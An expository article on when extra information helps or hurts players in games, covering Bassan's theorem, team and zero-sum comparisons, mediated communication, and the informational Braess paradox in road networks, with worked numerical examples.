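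The players need not have equal payoffs. Suppose two friends each choose between the beach, which is better in the sun, and a museum, which is better in the rain. Sun and rain are equally likely. If both go to the better place, the first friend gets 4 and the second gets 2. If both go to the worse place, they get 1 each, and if they go to different places, they get nothing. When neither knows the weather, they can both go to the beach and expect 2.5 and 1.5. When both know it, they can get 4 and 2, which is the most each can get in this game.

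However, informed players can still end up in a bad equilibrium. If each friend expects the other to go to the worse place, both do best by going there, and they get 1 each. The theorem shows that an equilibrium at least as good for everyone exists, but not that the players will play it.

The condition also has to hold for the information structure that the players end up with. If only player 1 learns something, it isn't enough that the players would agree on the best outcome if they were all informed. For example, suppose one of two sites has oil and the other is dry, and each is equally likely to be the one with oil. Player 1 can farm or drill at one of the sites. At the same time, player 2 can leave, stay, or lay a pipeline to one of the sites. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

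| | Player 2 leaves | Player 2 stays | Pipeline to the oil | Pipeline to the dry site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 farms | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, −10 |
| Player 1 drills for the oil | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 5, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Player 1 drills at the dry site | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −10 |

If neither player knows where the oil is, then in the best equilibrium player 1 farms, player 2 stays, and each gets 3. On average, player 1 would get only 2 by drilling at random, and player 2 would lose money by building a pipeline.

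If only player 1 knows where the oil is and player 2 stays, player 1 drills and gets 4 while player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 would lose 2.5 on average by guessing where to lay the pipeline, so player 2 leaves and each gets 1. If both know, player 1 drills for the oil, player 2 lays a pipeline to it, and each gets 5, the highest payoff in the table. Compared with informing nobody, informing both players makes everyone better off, and informing only player 1 makes everyone worse off. When only player 1 knows, the players disagree about which achievable outcome is best, because player 1 prefers the one that gives player 1 4 and player 2 nothing, while player 2 prefers the one that gives each of them 3.

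Bassan and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose no single combination in a set of possible payoffs (formally, a convex polyhedron) is best for everyone, so that at some point one player can gain only at another's expense. Then there is a game with those possible payoffs in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium under less information to every equilibrium under more. The card game fits this result, because each player's best outcome is to win $6 while the other gets nothing. But the converse doesn't imply that more information hurts someone in every game with such payoffs. In the fund game, each player would most like to keep their money while the other gives, yet informing both players made both better off.

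### Teams

In a team, every outcome gives all the players the same payoff, so whatever they know, the best outcome they can reach is the best for each of them. The theorem therefore covers any extra information given to any member, including when one member is informed and nobody was before. If the team's best equilibrium improves because that member chooses better, the others gain without learning anything.

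Two information structures are harder to compare when neither simply adds to the other. Suppose two members of a team must each press a red or a black button. Each color is equally likely to be correct, and each member has a tip that is right 80% of the time. They might both get the same tip, or separate tips whose errors are independent. The team earns 1 if both press the correct button, loses L if both press the wrong one, and gets nothing if they press different buttons.

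- If L is 0, the same tip gives the team 0.80 on average, and separate tips give 0.64, because both tips must be right.
- If L is 3, the same tip gives 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Separate tips are both wrong only 4% of the time, so they give 0.64 − 0.12 = 0.52.

Each member's tip is as accurate in one arrangement as in the other, but the team prefers one arrangement in the first game and the other in the second. So a ranking of arrangements that holds in every team game must depend on how the members' signals are linked as well as on how accurate each one is.

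Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, ranked information structures for two-player teams. They call one structure better than another if its highest equilibrium payoff is at least as high in every common-interest game. As in Blackwell's theorem, this holds when the players can randomly translate the better structure's signals into those of the other. Which translations count depends on how much the players may communicate, so they give separate conditions for ordinary equilibrium and for several kinds of correlated equilibrium.

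If the members cannot talk, each must translate their own signal without seeing the others'. Two people with separate tips can't turn them into identical tips this way. Two people with one shared tip also can't produce two independent ones, because two independent tips together carry more information about the correct button than one shared tip.

The members may use a shared coin toss in the translation, since it cannot give a team an unfair advantage. The team's average payoff with the coin is the average of its payoffs after heads and after tails, so the members could do at least as well by agreeing in advance to act as if the better side had come up. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) extends the ranking to teams of any finite size and makes this kind of linked noise central to the definition.

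### Zero-sum games

In finite zero-sum games, every equilibrium gives player 1 the same payoff, called the value of the game. It is the most that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does. If player 1 learns more, the strategy that guaranteed the old value is still available. It guarantees that value against every strategy of player 2, so it works even if player 2 knows that player 1 has learned something. The extra information therefore can't make player 1 worse off or player 2 better off.

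This argument fails in the card game, where player 1 would have liked to ignore the card but could not convince player 2 that it would be ignored. In a zero-sum game, player 1 doesn't need to convince player 2, but no change in information can be a Pareto improvement because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Pęski proved in 2008 exactly when one information structure is better for player 1 than another in every zero-sum game. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel restate the theorem and extend it to games with infinitely many signals and actions. Structure μ is at least as good for player 1 as structure ν if and only if there is some noise κ₁ for player 1's signals and some noise κ₂ for player 2's signals such that

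κ₁μ = κ₂ν.

If κ₁μ = κ₂ν, then μ is at least as good for player 1 as ν in every game. Noise in player 1's own signals can't help player 1, so μ is at least as good as κ₁μ, which equals κ₂ν. Noise in the opponent's signals can't hurt player 1, so κ₂ν is at least as good as ν. The harder half of the theorem is the converse, that if no such κ₁ and κ₂ exist, ν is strictly better for player 1 in some game.

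It follows that giving both players more information is not guaranteed to help either of them, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel point out. In the left-right game described earlier, for example, a public announcement hurt player 1. This happens even if the two states are not equally likely. If state A has probability p, player 1's expected payoff is (1 − p)/(2 − p) when nobody knows the state and (1 − p)/2 when both players do, so an announcement hurts player 1 whenever both states are possible.

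Lehrer and Rosenberg proved that there are almost no other limits on these effects. If only player 1 receives information, player 1's payoff cannot fall as the information becomes finer. Any pattern that meets this condition arises in some zero-sum game, so there is no general law of diminishing returns. If both players receive the same information, successive announcements can help player 1, then hurt them, then help them again, by any amounts. The only restriction is that the payoff must be a sum of separate terms, one for each announcement the players might hear.

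The guarantee for the recipient also holds in repeated games, where player 2 can learn from player 1's past actions. Lehrer and Rosenberg studied long repeated games in which only player 1 receives a signal. They showed that one signal is better for player 1 in every such game if and only if it is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

Outside zero-sum games, information can be guaranteed not to hurt the player who receives it if it stays secret. Amir and Lazzati (2016) proved this in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities* for games in which each player wants to choose a higher action when the others do and when the state is higher, such as price competition with uncertain demand. A player who secretly gets a better signal, in a sense close to Blackwell's, can match both the state and the others' actions more closely. The result covers only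 that player's payoff and holds the others' strategies fixed.

### Comparing the equilibria that information allows

Players can also benefit from information that reveals nothing about payoffs, such as the coin in the three-player game. Gossner (1997), in *Comparison of information structures*, ranked information structures of this kind by the equilibria they make possible. One structure is richer than another if, in every game, it allows all the correlated equilibria that the other allows. A richer structure can therefore always make every player as well off as the poorer one could.

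Gossner proved that one structure is richer than another if and only if the players can faithfully reproduce the other structure's signals from their own. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 see the roll of a die instead of a coin toss, and player 3 still sees nothing. Players 1 and 2 can treat an odd number as heads and an even number as tails. Player 1 also knows the exact number, but this doesn't matter, because the others' actions depend only on whether the number is odd.

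Giving players more information is not the same as giving them a richer structure, even if they can work out their old signals from the new ones. In Aumann's two-player game, players who saw the whole draw could work out their old partial signals, but the plan that relied on those signals would break down. A player who knows more can pretend to know less, but may no longer have an incentive to.

Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, extended this approach to public announcements about a state that affects payoffs. An oracle is an outside source, such as a weather forecaster, that can publicly announce anything it knows. The players also have fixed private information. One oracle dominates another if, in every game and whatever announcement strategy the other uses, the first has a strategy that produces exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

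This definition is stricter than Gossner's, because the dominant oracle must be able to avoid adding equilibria. Lagziel and colleagues chose it because an oracle cannot control which equilibrium the players reach after its announcement, and some of the added equilibria might be worse for everyone.

In their example, two rock bands will each play in the same city today or tomorrow. A storm will hit on one of the two days, with equal probability. If both play on the dry day, each earns $1 million. If only one does, it earns $2.6 million and the other loses $100,000. If both play in the storm, each loses $300,000.

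When both bands know the forecast, each does best to play on the dry day whatever the other does, so each earns $1 million. When only band 1 knows it, band 1 still plays on the dry day and expects $1.8 million, while band 2 guesses and expects $450,000. When neither knows it, they can agree to play on different days, and each expects $1.25 million, so a forecast that both hear costs each band $250,000. If they instead choose days by tossing separate coins, which is also an equilibrium, each expects $800,000, so a forecast that both hear makes each better off.

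In the full example, a public announcement can inform one band but not the other. Besides the day of the storm, the state includes a label, 1 or 2, which has no effect on payoffs. Band 2 always knows the label, but if the label is 2, it doesn't know the day of the storm. Band 1 knows only that the state is one of two possibilities, such as "storm today, label 1" or "storm tomorrow, label 2". If a forecaster announces the label, band 1 can work out the day of the storm, while band 2 learns nothing because it already knows the label.

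Lagziel and colleagues proved that, among oracles that do not randomise their announcements, one dominates another if and only if it can produce the same beliefs in all the players at once, given what each already knows. Under this test, a forecaster who can announce the label may dominate one who knows only the day of the storm, even if the first forecaster does not always know the day. The test is stricter if oracles can randomise. In that case, if the players' private information never lets them all agree that some states are impossible, one oracle dominates another only if it can distinguish every pair of states that the other can.

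### When a small loss of information helps everyone

Most of these results rank information across many games at once. Outside zero-sum games, this can make small differences in information look very large. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) considers defining the distance between two information structures as the largest difference they can make to equilibrium payoffs in any game with payoffs in a fixed range. It finds that this measure is mostly trivial, so it does little to show which structures are close.

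Bertschinger and colleagues instead take one game and one of its equilibria, and ask what happens if the signals change slightly. Let V be a player's expected payoff, and let f be a measure of the player's information, such as mutual information. Both depend on the signals' probabilities. The gradients ∇V and ∇f are the directions in which a small change to these probabilities raises V and f fastest. If neither gradient is zero and they point in different directions, some small change raises the player's payoff while lowering their information. If they point in the same direction, no small change does this, to a first approximation.

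For a change to raise all the players' payoffs and lower all their information, it must satisfy every player's conditions at once. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, such a change exists unless there are weights λᵢ and μᵢ, none negative and not all zero, for which

Σ λᵢ∇Vᵢ = Σ μᵢ∇fᵢ.

In a two-player zero-sum game, ∇V₁ and ∇V₂ sum to zero. Equal weights on the two payoffs and zero weights on the information therefore satisfy the equation, so no change can help both players. In most other games, no such weights exist if enough of the probabilities can vary separately. With two payoffs and two measures of information, four such probabilities are usually enough.

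For example, suppose a card is equally likely to be red or black, and two partners see the same tip about its colour before each names a colour. If both are right, player 1 gets $6 and player 2 gets $5 when the card is red, and each gets $2 when it is black. Otherwise they get nothing. Let x be the probability that the tip is right when the card is red, and y the probability that it is right when the card is black. If both follow the tip, which is an equilibrium, player 1 expects 3x + y dollars and player 2 expects 2.5x + y.

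At first, x and y are both 0.80, so the partners expect $3.20 and $2.80. If x rises to 0.81 and y falls to 0.78, they expect $3.21 and $2.805. Both gain because the new tip is more accurate about the colour that pays more, even though it is less informative overall (its mutual information with the colour falls from 0.278 to 0.269 bits).

Now suppose a red card pays the first player $6 and the second $2, and a black card pays them $2 and $6. Their payoffs are 3x + y and x + 3y, which add up to 4(x + y). Near the starting point, the tip's information rises and falls with x + y. A small change to x and y that lowers the information therefore lowers the sum of the payoffs, so it cannot raise both.

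The first version of this game meets the condition of Bassan and colleagues, because both partners would most like to know the colour and name it. Adding noise to the tip therefore can't improve their best equilibrium. Changing the tip's accuracy from 0.80 for both colours to 0.81 for red cards and 0.78 for black ones doesn't contradict this, because noise alone couldn't raise the accuracy for red cards to 0.81 without lowering it below 0.78 for black ones.

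Bertschinger and colleagues also computed the effects of more information in the game where two firms choose their outputs in turn and the follower sees the leader's output through a noisy signal. In their version, players are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, so payoffs change smoothly with the noise. Depending on the initial noise level, slightly more information could help both firms, hurt both, or help either one at the other's expense.

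### Reports through a mediator

In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (November 2026), Dai and Merotto proved that in a class of games, information from a mediator never hurts any player. Each player has private information, called a type, such as the strength of demand for a firm's product. Players report their types to a mediator, who knows only these reports and privately recommends an action to each player. Players can lie or ignore the recommendation, but the result concerns equilibria in which they do neither. In these equilibria, every type of every player is at least as well off as in the only equilibrium without communication. If one type of a player strictly gains, so does every other type of that player. The result is stronger than a rise in expected payoffs because it holds even after players learn their own types.

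The result comes from the shape of the payoffs. If player i has type θᵢ and chooses action aᵢ, and A is the sum of the others' actions, player i's payoff is

(α + φθᵢ + ρA − ½aᵢ)·aᵢ + (β + ψθᵢ)·A,

plus a term that depends only on θᵢ. The best response, α + φθᵢ + ρA, is a straight-line function of the others' actions, and ρ is positive, so players want to act more when the others do. Types are independent, so a player's own type reveals nothing about anyone else's.

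Because best responses are linear, the average action is the same whatever the mediator reveals, as long as players follow the recommendations. Now suppose a player draws a report at random from the distribution of types instead of telling the truth. On average, this player faces the same total action from the others as without communication, but the total may vary with the report. A player who responds as well as possible to an expected total A gets

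½(α + φθᵢ + ρA)² + (β + ψθᵢ)·A.

This expression contains the square of A, so variation in A around the same average can only raise the expression's average value. For example, the average of 1² and 3² is 5, which is more than 2². The random report therefore gives the player at least as much as no communication would. Since players choose to tell the truth, doing so must give them at least as much as the random report. The argument would fail if the mediator could read the players' types directly, because players would then have no choice of report.

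The guarantee has no practical effect in games where the players would never tell a mediator anything useful. Dai and Merotto show that this happens when the types that want to take higher actions benefit less from higher actions by others. For example, a firm with high costs charges more but earns less from each customer it gains when a rival raises its price. Firms that compete on price and have private information about their costs therefore cannot share it through a mediator.

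If the firms' private information is about demand instead, the mediator can sometimes help them. A firm that reports low demand leads its rivals to set lower prices on average, but the mediator can compensate it with information about those rivals. This works only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells an amount equal to its own demand level, minus half its price, plus a quarter of its rival's price. Dai and Merotto's formula implies that the mediator can help only if the lowest possible demand level is less than a fifth of the average.

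The players in this application are the firms, so the result doesn't extend to their customers. Dai and Merotto cite RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. In a model of that market, the players would be the landlords, so every player could gain while tenants paid more.

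## When does telling some drivers about a road slow everyone down?

Telling some drivers about a road slows everyone down when those drivers crowd onto it and push its previous users onto other roads that the newly informed drivers also need. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) worked out which road networks prevent this. On these networks, drivers who learn of a road never end up with longer journeys, but the other drivers' journeys can still get longer.

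Here, information means learning that a road exists, so the comparisons are between journeys before and after the discovery.

### Traffic when drivers know different roads

Suppose each road has a cost, such as the minutes it takes to drive, that stays the same or rises as traffic on it grows. Each driver is too small a part of the traffic to affect these costs alone. A *Wardrop equilibrium* is a traffic pattern in which no driver has a quicker route among those the driver knows. In the original version, which J. G. Wardrop described in 1952, everyone knows every road. Acemoglu and colleagues instead divide drivers into groups that know different roads. If c(r) is the total cost of the roads on route r, traffic is in equilibrium when

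c(r) ≤ c(r′)

for every route r that a group uses and every route r′ that the same group knows. All the routes that one group uses therefore take equally long, but groups that know different roads can have journeys of different lengths. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists and that each road has the same cost in every equilibrium. Unlike in many other games, there is no doubt about which equilibria to compare.

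In the simplest case, information helps everyone. One unit of traffic, say a thousand cars, uses a road with travel time x, where x is the traffic on it, so everyone's travel time is 1. Half the drivers then learn of a parallel road with travel time x + 0.25. If all of them took it, their travel time would be 0.75, compared with 0.5 on the old road, so some stay on the old road. Travel times are equal when 0.375 units take the new road and 0.625 stay on the old one. Everyone's travel time is then 0.625, including that of the drivers who don't know about the new road. Telling the other half doesn't change travel times, because they are already the same on both roads.

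If only a fifth of the drivers learn of the new road, they all take it and have a travel time of 0.45, while the other drivers have a travel time of 0.80. Both groups are better off than when nobody knew. Telling the other drivers too would reduce their travel time from 0.80 to 0.625, but increase it from 0.45 to 0.625 for those who already knew.

### Braess's network

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can lengthen every journey even if the amount of traffic stays the same. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) reproduce his numbers in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*. Six units of traffic travel from an origin to a destination through one of two junctions, U or V. The roads from the origin to U and from V to the destination each take 10x minutes, where x is the number of units of traffic on that road. The roads from the origin to V and from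 U to the destination each take 50 + x minutes.

Half the traffic goes through each junction, so every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. Now suppose all the drivers learn of a link from U to V that takes 10 + x minutes. A driver who used both quick roads and the link would at first need only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes, so drivers switch to this middle route until each of the three routes has two units of traffic. The quick roads then carry four units each and take 40 minutes. The outer routes take 40 + 52 = 92 minutes and the middle route takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 minutes, so everyone's journey is nine minutes longer than before.

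If only some drivers in the same network learn of the link, and z units use the middle route, that route takes 70 + 11z minutes and each outer route takes 83 + 4.5z. The middle route is quicker while z is below 2, so every informed driver uses it up to that point.

| Traffic that knows of the link | Informed drivers take | Uninformed drivers take |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83 |
| 1 unit of 6 | 81 | 87.5 |
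| 1.5 units | 86.5 | 89.75 |
| 2 units | 92 | 92 |
| All 6 units | 92 | – |

Telling fewer than about a fifth of the drivers about the link helps them and hurts the rest, compared with telling nobody. Telling more than that hurts everyone. The harm comes from many drivers learning of the link. One driver's choice doesn't change the traffic, so no single driver loses by learning of it.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a standard result that explains why equilibrium traffic can get worse when drivers have more options. The traffic settles into the pattern, among those that the drivers' knowledge allows, that minimises

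Φ = Σₑ ∫₀^(xₑ) cₑ(z) dz,

where xₑ is the traffic on road e and cₑ is its cost. If we imagine cars joining each road one after another, Φ adds up the cost that each car meets on joining. It leaves out the delay that the car adds for those already there. Learning of a road can only lower Φ, because the old traffic pattern is still possible, but it can raise the total delay. In Braess's network, Φ falls from 399 to 386 while the total delay rises from 498 to 552.

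Kelly, in *Network routing*, describes a variant in which drivers learn about random delays ahead. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, gives the numbers. All drivers know that the link exists, but it takes 10 + x + R minutes, where R is equally likely to be 30 (roadworks) or 0 (no roadworks). If nobody knows R, drivers expect the link to take 25 + x. The middle route would then take at least 30 + 25 + 30 = 85 minutes on average, so nobody uses it and every journey takes 83. If everyone knows R, they avoid the link when there are roadworks and take 83 minutes, but use it when there are none and take 92. The average is then 87.5, so telling all drivers about the roadworks adds 4.5 minutes to the average journey. Here the drivers learn a state, like the colour of the card, and everyone learns it. Telling only some drivers about an incident can have a different effect.

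### One group learns of one road and both groups lose

The *informational Braess' paradox* occurs when one group of drivers learns of more roads, the other groups' knowledge stays the same, and the first group's travel time rises. The other groups' travel times can rise, fall or stay the same. If all drivers belong to one group and learn of a single new road, this is the same as Braess's paradox.

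In one example from Acemoglu and colleagues, drivers use each road in only one direction, whereas they could use Braess's link in both. Roads A and B run from the origin to a junction, roads C and D run from the junction to the destination, and a bypass runs directly from the origin to the destination. Group 1 has 3.25 units of traffic and knows about B, C and the bypass. Group 2 has 1 unit and knows about A, D and the bypass. Group 1 then learns about A.

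| Road | Cost with traffic x | Traffic before | Cost before | Traffic after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| B | x + 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 4x/3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 2.00 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Bypass | x | 2.5 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

At first, 0.75 units of group 1 take B and C, which have travel times of 1.50 and 1.00, and the group's other 2.5 units take the bypass. All of group 2 takes A and D, which have travel times of 0.50 and 2.00. Every driver's total travel time is therefore 2.50.

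When group 1 learns of A, the route along A and C takes only 1.50, so some of group 1's drivers switch to it. If group 2 stayed where it was, group 1's travel time would fall to 2.25. But A would become so busy that group 2's travel time would be about 2.92, and group 2 knows that the bypass would take only 2.25. All of group 2 therefore moves to the bypass, where more than half of group 1 still drives. In the new equilibrium, 1.5 units of group 1 take A and C, everyone else takes the bypass, and every driver's travel time is 2.75.

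Group 1 would be better off if all its members ignored A, but then A and C would again cost 1.50 and each driver would want to use them. The card player who wished to ignore the card had a similar problem. The paradox doesn't depend on these exact numbers, since Acemoglu and colleagues found infinitely many sets of linear costs that produce it on this network.

The effect of telling group 1 also depends on what group 2 knows, as we can see by working out the equilibrium when either group knows all five roads.

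| Who knows all five roads | Group 1 pays | Group 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Only group 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Only group 2 | 2.90 | 2.30 |
| Both groups | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Compared with telling neither group, telling only group 1 slows both groups and raises group 1's travel time by 0.25. Telling only group 2 helps group 2 but slows group 1. If group 2 already knows every road, telling group 1 lowers group 1's travel time from 2.90 to 2.75.

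### Which networks rule out the paradox

A network is linearly independent if every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Any number of parallel roads form such a network, and so does a single road that later forks into several roads to the destination. Roads A and B followed by C and D, without the bypass, do not form one, because each road belongs to two of the four routes. But this network consists of two linearly independent parts joined in series, since all traffic must pass through the junction between them.

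Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the informational Braess' paradox can't occur on a network that is linearly independent or made of linearly independent parts joined in series. No combination of costs, traffic and knowledge on such a network can make a group worse off by learning of more roads. On any other network, some combination can. Adding the bypass to roads A, B, C and D makes the paradox possible because some traffic no longer passes through the junction.

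Braess's original paradox can occur on fewer networks. Igal Milchtaich proved that it can occur on every network except series-parallel ones, in which no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. Braess's own network isn't series-parallel, because one route could use the link from U to V and another could use it from V to U. Roads A, B, C and D with the bypass form a series-parallel network, so adding a road there can't slow down drivers who all know every road.

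This weaker condition is also enough in one case where drivers' knowledge differs. Suppose every group but one knows all the roads, and the last group then learns of all the roads it was missing. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this group can't lose by learning of them if the network is series-parallel, but can lose on any other network. That is why group 1 gained in the example when group 2 already knew every road.

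| Network | Can a group lose by learning of a road? | Can the last ignorant group lose by learning everything? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads | No | No |
| A and B, then C and D | No | No |
| The same roads with a bypass | Yes | No |
| Braess's network | Yes | Yes |

A computer can check whether a network is safe in time proportional to the network's size, but few real networks would pass. Roman and Turrini (2019) point out in *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* that any street grid contains Braess's network. However, failing the test shows only that some costs and traffic levels would cause harm. Acemoglu and colleagues left open how common such conditions are and whether anyone can detect the paradox on real roads.

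### Why the informed drivers are safe

The proof relies on a lemma about linearly independent networks. Divide the routes into two sets, R and S. Suppose that traffic changes so that the routes in R carry no more in total than before, and the routes in S carry no less. If c(r) is the cost of route r before the change and c̃(r) is its cost afterwards, then

max over R of [c(r) − c̃(r)] ≥ min over S of [c(r) − c̃(r)].

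The largest saving on any route in R is at least as big as the smallest saving on any route in S, where a negative saving means a longer journey. So if every route in R becomes slower, at least one route in S does too. With parallel roads, the inequality holds because at least one road in R has no more traffic than before, so it isn't slower, and at least one road in S has no less, so it isn't quicker.

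Now suppose group 1 learned of a road on such a network and ended up with longer journeys. Let R be the set of routes that became slower, and S the set of all other routes.

- Any group whose journeys became longer must have used only routes in R before the change. If it had used a route in S, it could have stayed on it and paid no more than before.
- Any group whose journeys did not become longer must use only routes in S now. It already knew these routes, because only group 1 learned anything. If it now used a route in R, that route would have given it a shorter journey before the change.

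So the routes in R lose any traffic from groups that did not lose time, and they gain none from the groups that did, because all of those drivers were already using R. R therefore carries no more traffic than before, and S carries no less. But every route in R became slower and no route in S did, which the lemma rules out. If the network has several parts in series, a driver's total travel time is the sum of the times on each part, so applying the argument to each part separately is enough.

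The argument also needs S to contain at least one route. Another lemma, which Acemoglu and colleagues derive from Milchtaich's work, guarantees this. It shows that when one or more groups learn of more roads on a linearly independent network, at least one group's travel time does not rise. The lemma does not identify which group, but the theorem shows that when only one group learns of more roads, that group's travel time does not rise.

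The same proof can't be used to show that the other groups don't lose. If group 1 gained and another group lost, group 1 might now be using a route that it hadn't known about before and that had become slower. The second step of the argument would then fail.

### What happens to everyone else

Roman and Turrini use two parallel roads to show that telling some drivers about a road can slow down the others. The first road always has a travel time of 2, and the second has a travel time equal to the amount of traffic on it. Group 1 has one unit of traffic and knows only the first road, so its travel time is 2. Group 2 also has one unit but knows both roads and uses the second, so its travel time is 1. (The paper starts group 1 on the second road, but its totals fit only the version given here.) When group 1 learns of the second road, everyone uses it and the travel time there rises to 2, which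 is no improvement for group 1 and twice as long as before for group 2.

If neither group had known of the second road, both would have had a travel time of 2. Telling only group 2 about it is a Pareto improvement, since group 2's travel time falls to 1 and group 1's stays at 2. Telling group 1 as well removes the whole gain.

Roman and Turrini conclude that in any network with at least two routes, telling some drivers about more roads can raise the total cost to all drivers. Alqithami (2026), in *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, proves a similar result for drivers who remember more of the available routes. Suppose one unit of traffic can use a road that costs 1 or a road that costs x, where x is the amount of traffic on it. The total cost is 1 when everyone remembers both roads, and falls to its minimum of 0.75 when half the drivers have forgotten the second. Like a toll, forgetting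 keeps some drivers off the second road, but only those who remember it benefit. Their cost falls to 0.5, while the cost to the others stays at 1.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that when each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, the total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest total that a planner could achieve by directing drivers along roads they know. The same limit was already known for drivers who all know every road, so differences in knowledge do not raise the worst-case ratio.

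With such costs, telling drivers about roads can therefore raise the total by at most a third. Knowing more roads can't raise the planner's best total, and the equilibrium total before the change was at least as high as the planner's best. Roman and Turrini's example reaches this limit, with the total rising from 3 to 4. The version of Braess's network in *On Information Controls* (2026) also reaches it, as the total cost for one unit of traffic rises from 1.5 to 2 when drivers learn of a zero-cost link. A single group's cost can rise by more than a third, as group 2's does when it doubles. If costs can rise steeply as roads fill up, there is no fixed limit even on the total.

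### Rings and other networks with several destinations

So far, all drivers have had the same origin and destination. Roman and Turrini considered rings, where different groups travel between different points and each has only two routes, clockwise and anticlockwise. In their model, the travel time on each section depends on the combined traffic in both directions, and a group may know one route or both. They concluded that learning the second route never makes a group slower.

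For example, suppose a ring of roads connects towns X, Y and Z. With x units of traffic, the road between X and Y takes time 2x, and the other two roads each take time x. One unit of traffic goes from X to Y and knows only the direct road, so its travel time is 2. Another unit goes from X to Z on the direct road, and its travel time is 1. When the first group learns that it can go through Z, a quarter of it does, and the whole group's travel time falls to 1.5. The second group now shares its road with this traffic, so its travel time rises to 1.25. As with a single destination, only the drivers who learn about a new route are guaranteed not to be slowed down.

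Roman and Turrini's conclusion about rings was correct, but Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *When does additional information lead to longer travel time in multi-origin-destination networks?*, found flaws in the proof that they considered impossible to repair. One step required at least one group not to lose, which Roman and Turrini had not fully proved for rings with any number of groups. Chen and colleagues proved the result by a different method and also found exactly which undirected networks with several origins and destinations are safe. The network available to each group must be safe on its own, meaning that it consists of linearly independent parts in series. If two groups' networks overlap, they must share whole parts, and each shared part must either have the same two endpoints for both groups or be a ring.

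Roman and Turrini suggest this could matter for evacuating a stadium. If each seating block has a single exit onto a ring-shaped walkway, telling some spectators about the other way round can't slow those spectators down. This guarantee fails if people can also walk between blocks before leaving. Even with single exits, the guarantee doesn't cover spectators who were told nothing, so it is a weak basis for an evacuation plan.

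With one origin and destination, every network that allows Braess's paradox also allows the informational version. But on rings with several destinations, improving a road can slow some group down, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, while learning of a road can't slow down the group that learns of it. *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox* (2026) identifies the systems of routes on which improving a road or reducing traffic can never slow any group down, provided each group's available routes stay fixed.

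### Drivers with apps and memories

The equilibrium calculations assume that drivers know how long each route will take. Bittihn and Schadschneider simulated Braess's network with drivers who had imperfect information. All the drivers knew of the link whenever it existed, so the simulations test Braess's paradox, not the effect of telling only some drivers about a road. Cars moved forward one cell at a time, and only into an empty cell, so queues could form and block junctions. Drivers made the same trip repeatedly and usually chose the route they expected to be quickest, but one time in ten they chose at random. They ignored small differences between routes.

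In the simulations, drivers with an app received estimates based on how many cars were on each road at that moment, while drivers without one relied on their own last 30 trips. The researchers tested four combinations of traffic and link length. The link should have shortened journeys in two of them and lengthened journeys in the other two.

Drivers who relied on memory settled close to the expected equilibrium in all four cases. Drivers with apps also settled close to it when traffic was light, but in heavier traffic they kept switching between routes. In one of the cases where the link should have helped, app users had longer journeys than they would have without the link. The app's estimates left out waiting times at junctions and became less accurate as queues formed there.

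In a companion study, *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (2020), Bittihn and Schadschneider mixed the two kinds of driver. They tested one case in which the link should have lengthened journeys from about 764 time steps to between 895 and 978, depending on the equilibrium. They varied the share of app users from none to all in steps of 25 percentage points. Journeys were longer with the link at every share, so neither apps nor experience prevented the paradox in this case. Drivers also switched routes more often as the share of app users rose. One case can't establish how common the paradox is.

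## How many drivers should be told about road conditions?

The share of drivers who should be told is sometimes half, sometimes anything above a quarter, and sometimes only a small minority. It depends on how each road's travel time responds to traffic and on whether the roads are slow on the same days. All the drivers here know the roads, unlike in the informational Braess' paradox, and some also learn the state, such as whether an accident has slowed one road today.

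Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between two roads each day, and a share f of the drivers learns the state before setting out.

### A safe road that never gets busy

The safe road always takes 1 unit of time. The risky road takes x units on good days and x + 1 on bad days, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Good and bad days are equally likely. If nobody knows which kind of day it is, drivers expect the risky road to take x + 0.5 units. Half of them use it, and everyone expects to travel for 1 unit.

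Informed drivers take the safe road on bad days, because the risky road then costs at least 1 even when it is empty. On good days they take the risky road, which costs less than 1 unless all the traffic is on it. If u is the amount of uninformed traffic on the risky road, that road carries u + f on good days and u on bad days. An uninformed driver who uses it therefore pays, on average,

½(u + f) + ½(u + 1) = u + (1 + f)/2.

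The uninformed use both roads, so this must equal the safe road's cost of 1, which gives u = (1 − f)/2. The informed pay 1 on bad days and u + f, or (1 + f)/2, on good days. The expected costs are therefore

- (3 + f)/4 for an informed driver,
- 1 for an uninformed driver, and
- 1 − f(1 − f)/4 for the average driver.

| Share informed | Informed pay | Uninformed pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 |
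| A quarter | 0.813 | 1 | 0.953 |
| Half | 0.875 | 1 | 0.9375 |
| Three quarters | 0.938 | 1 | 0.953 |
| All | 1 | – | 1 |

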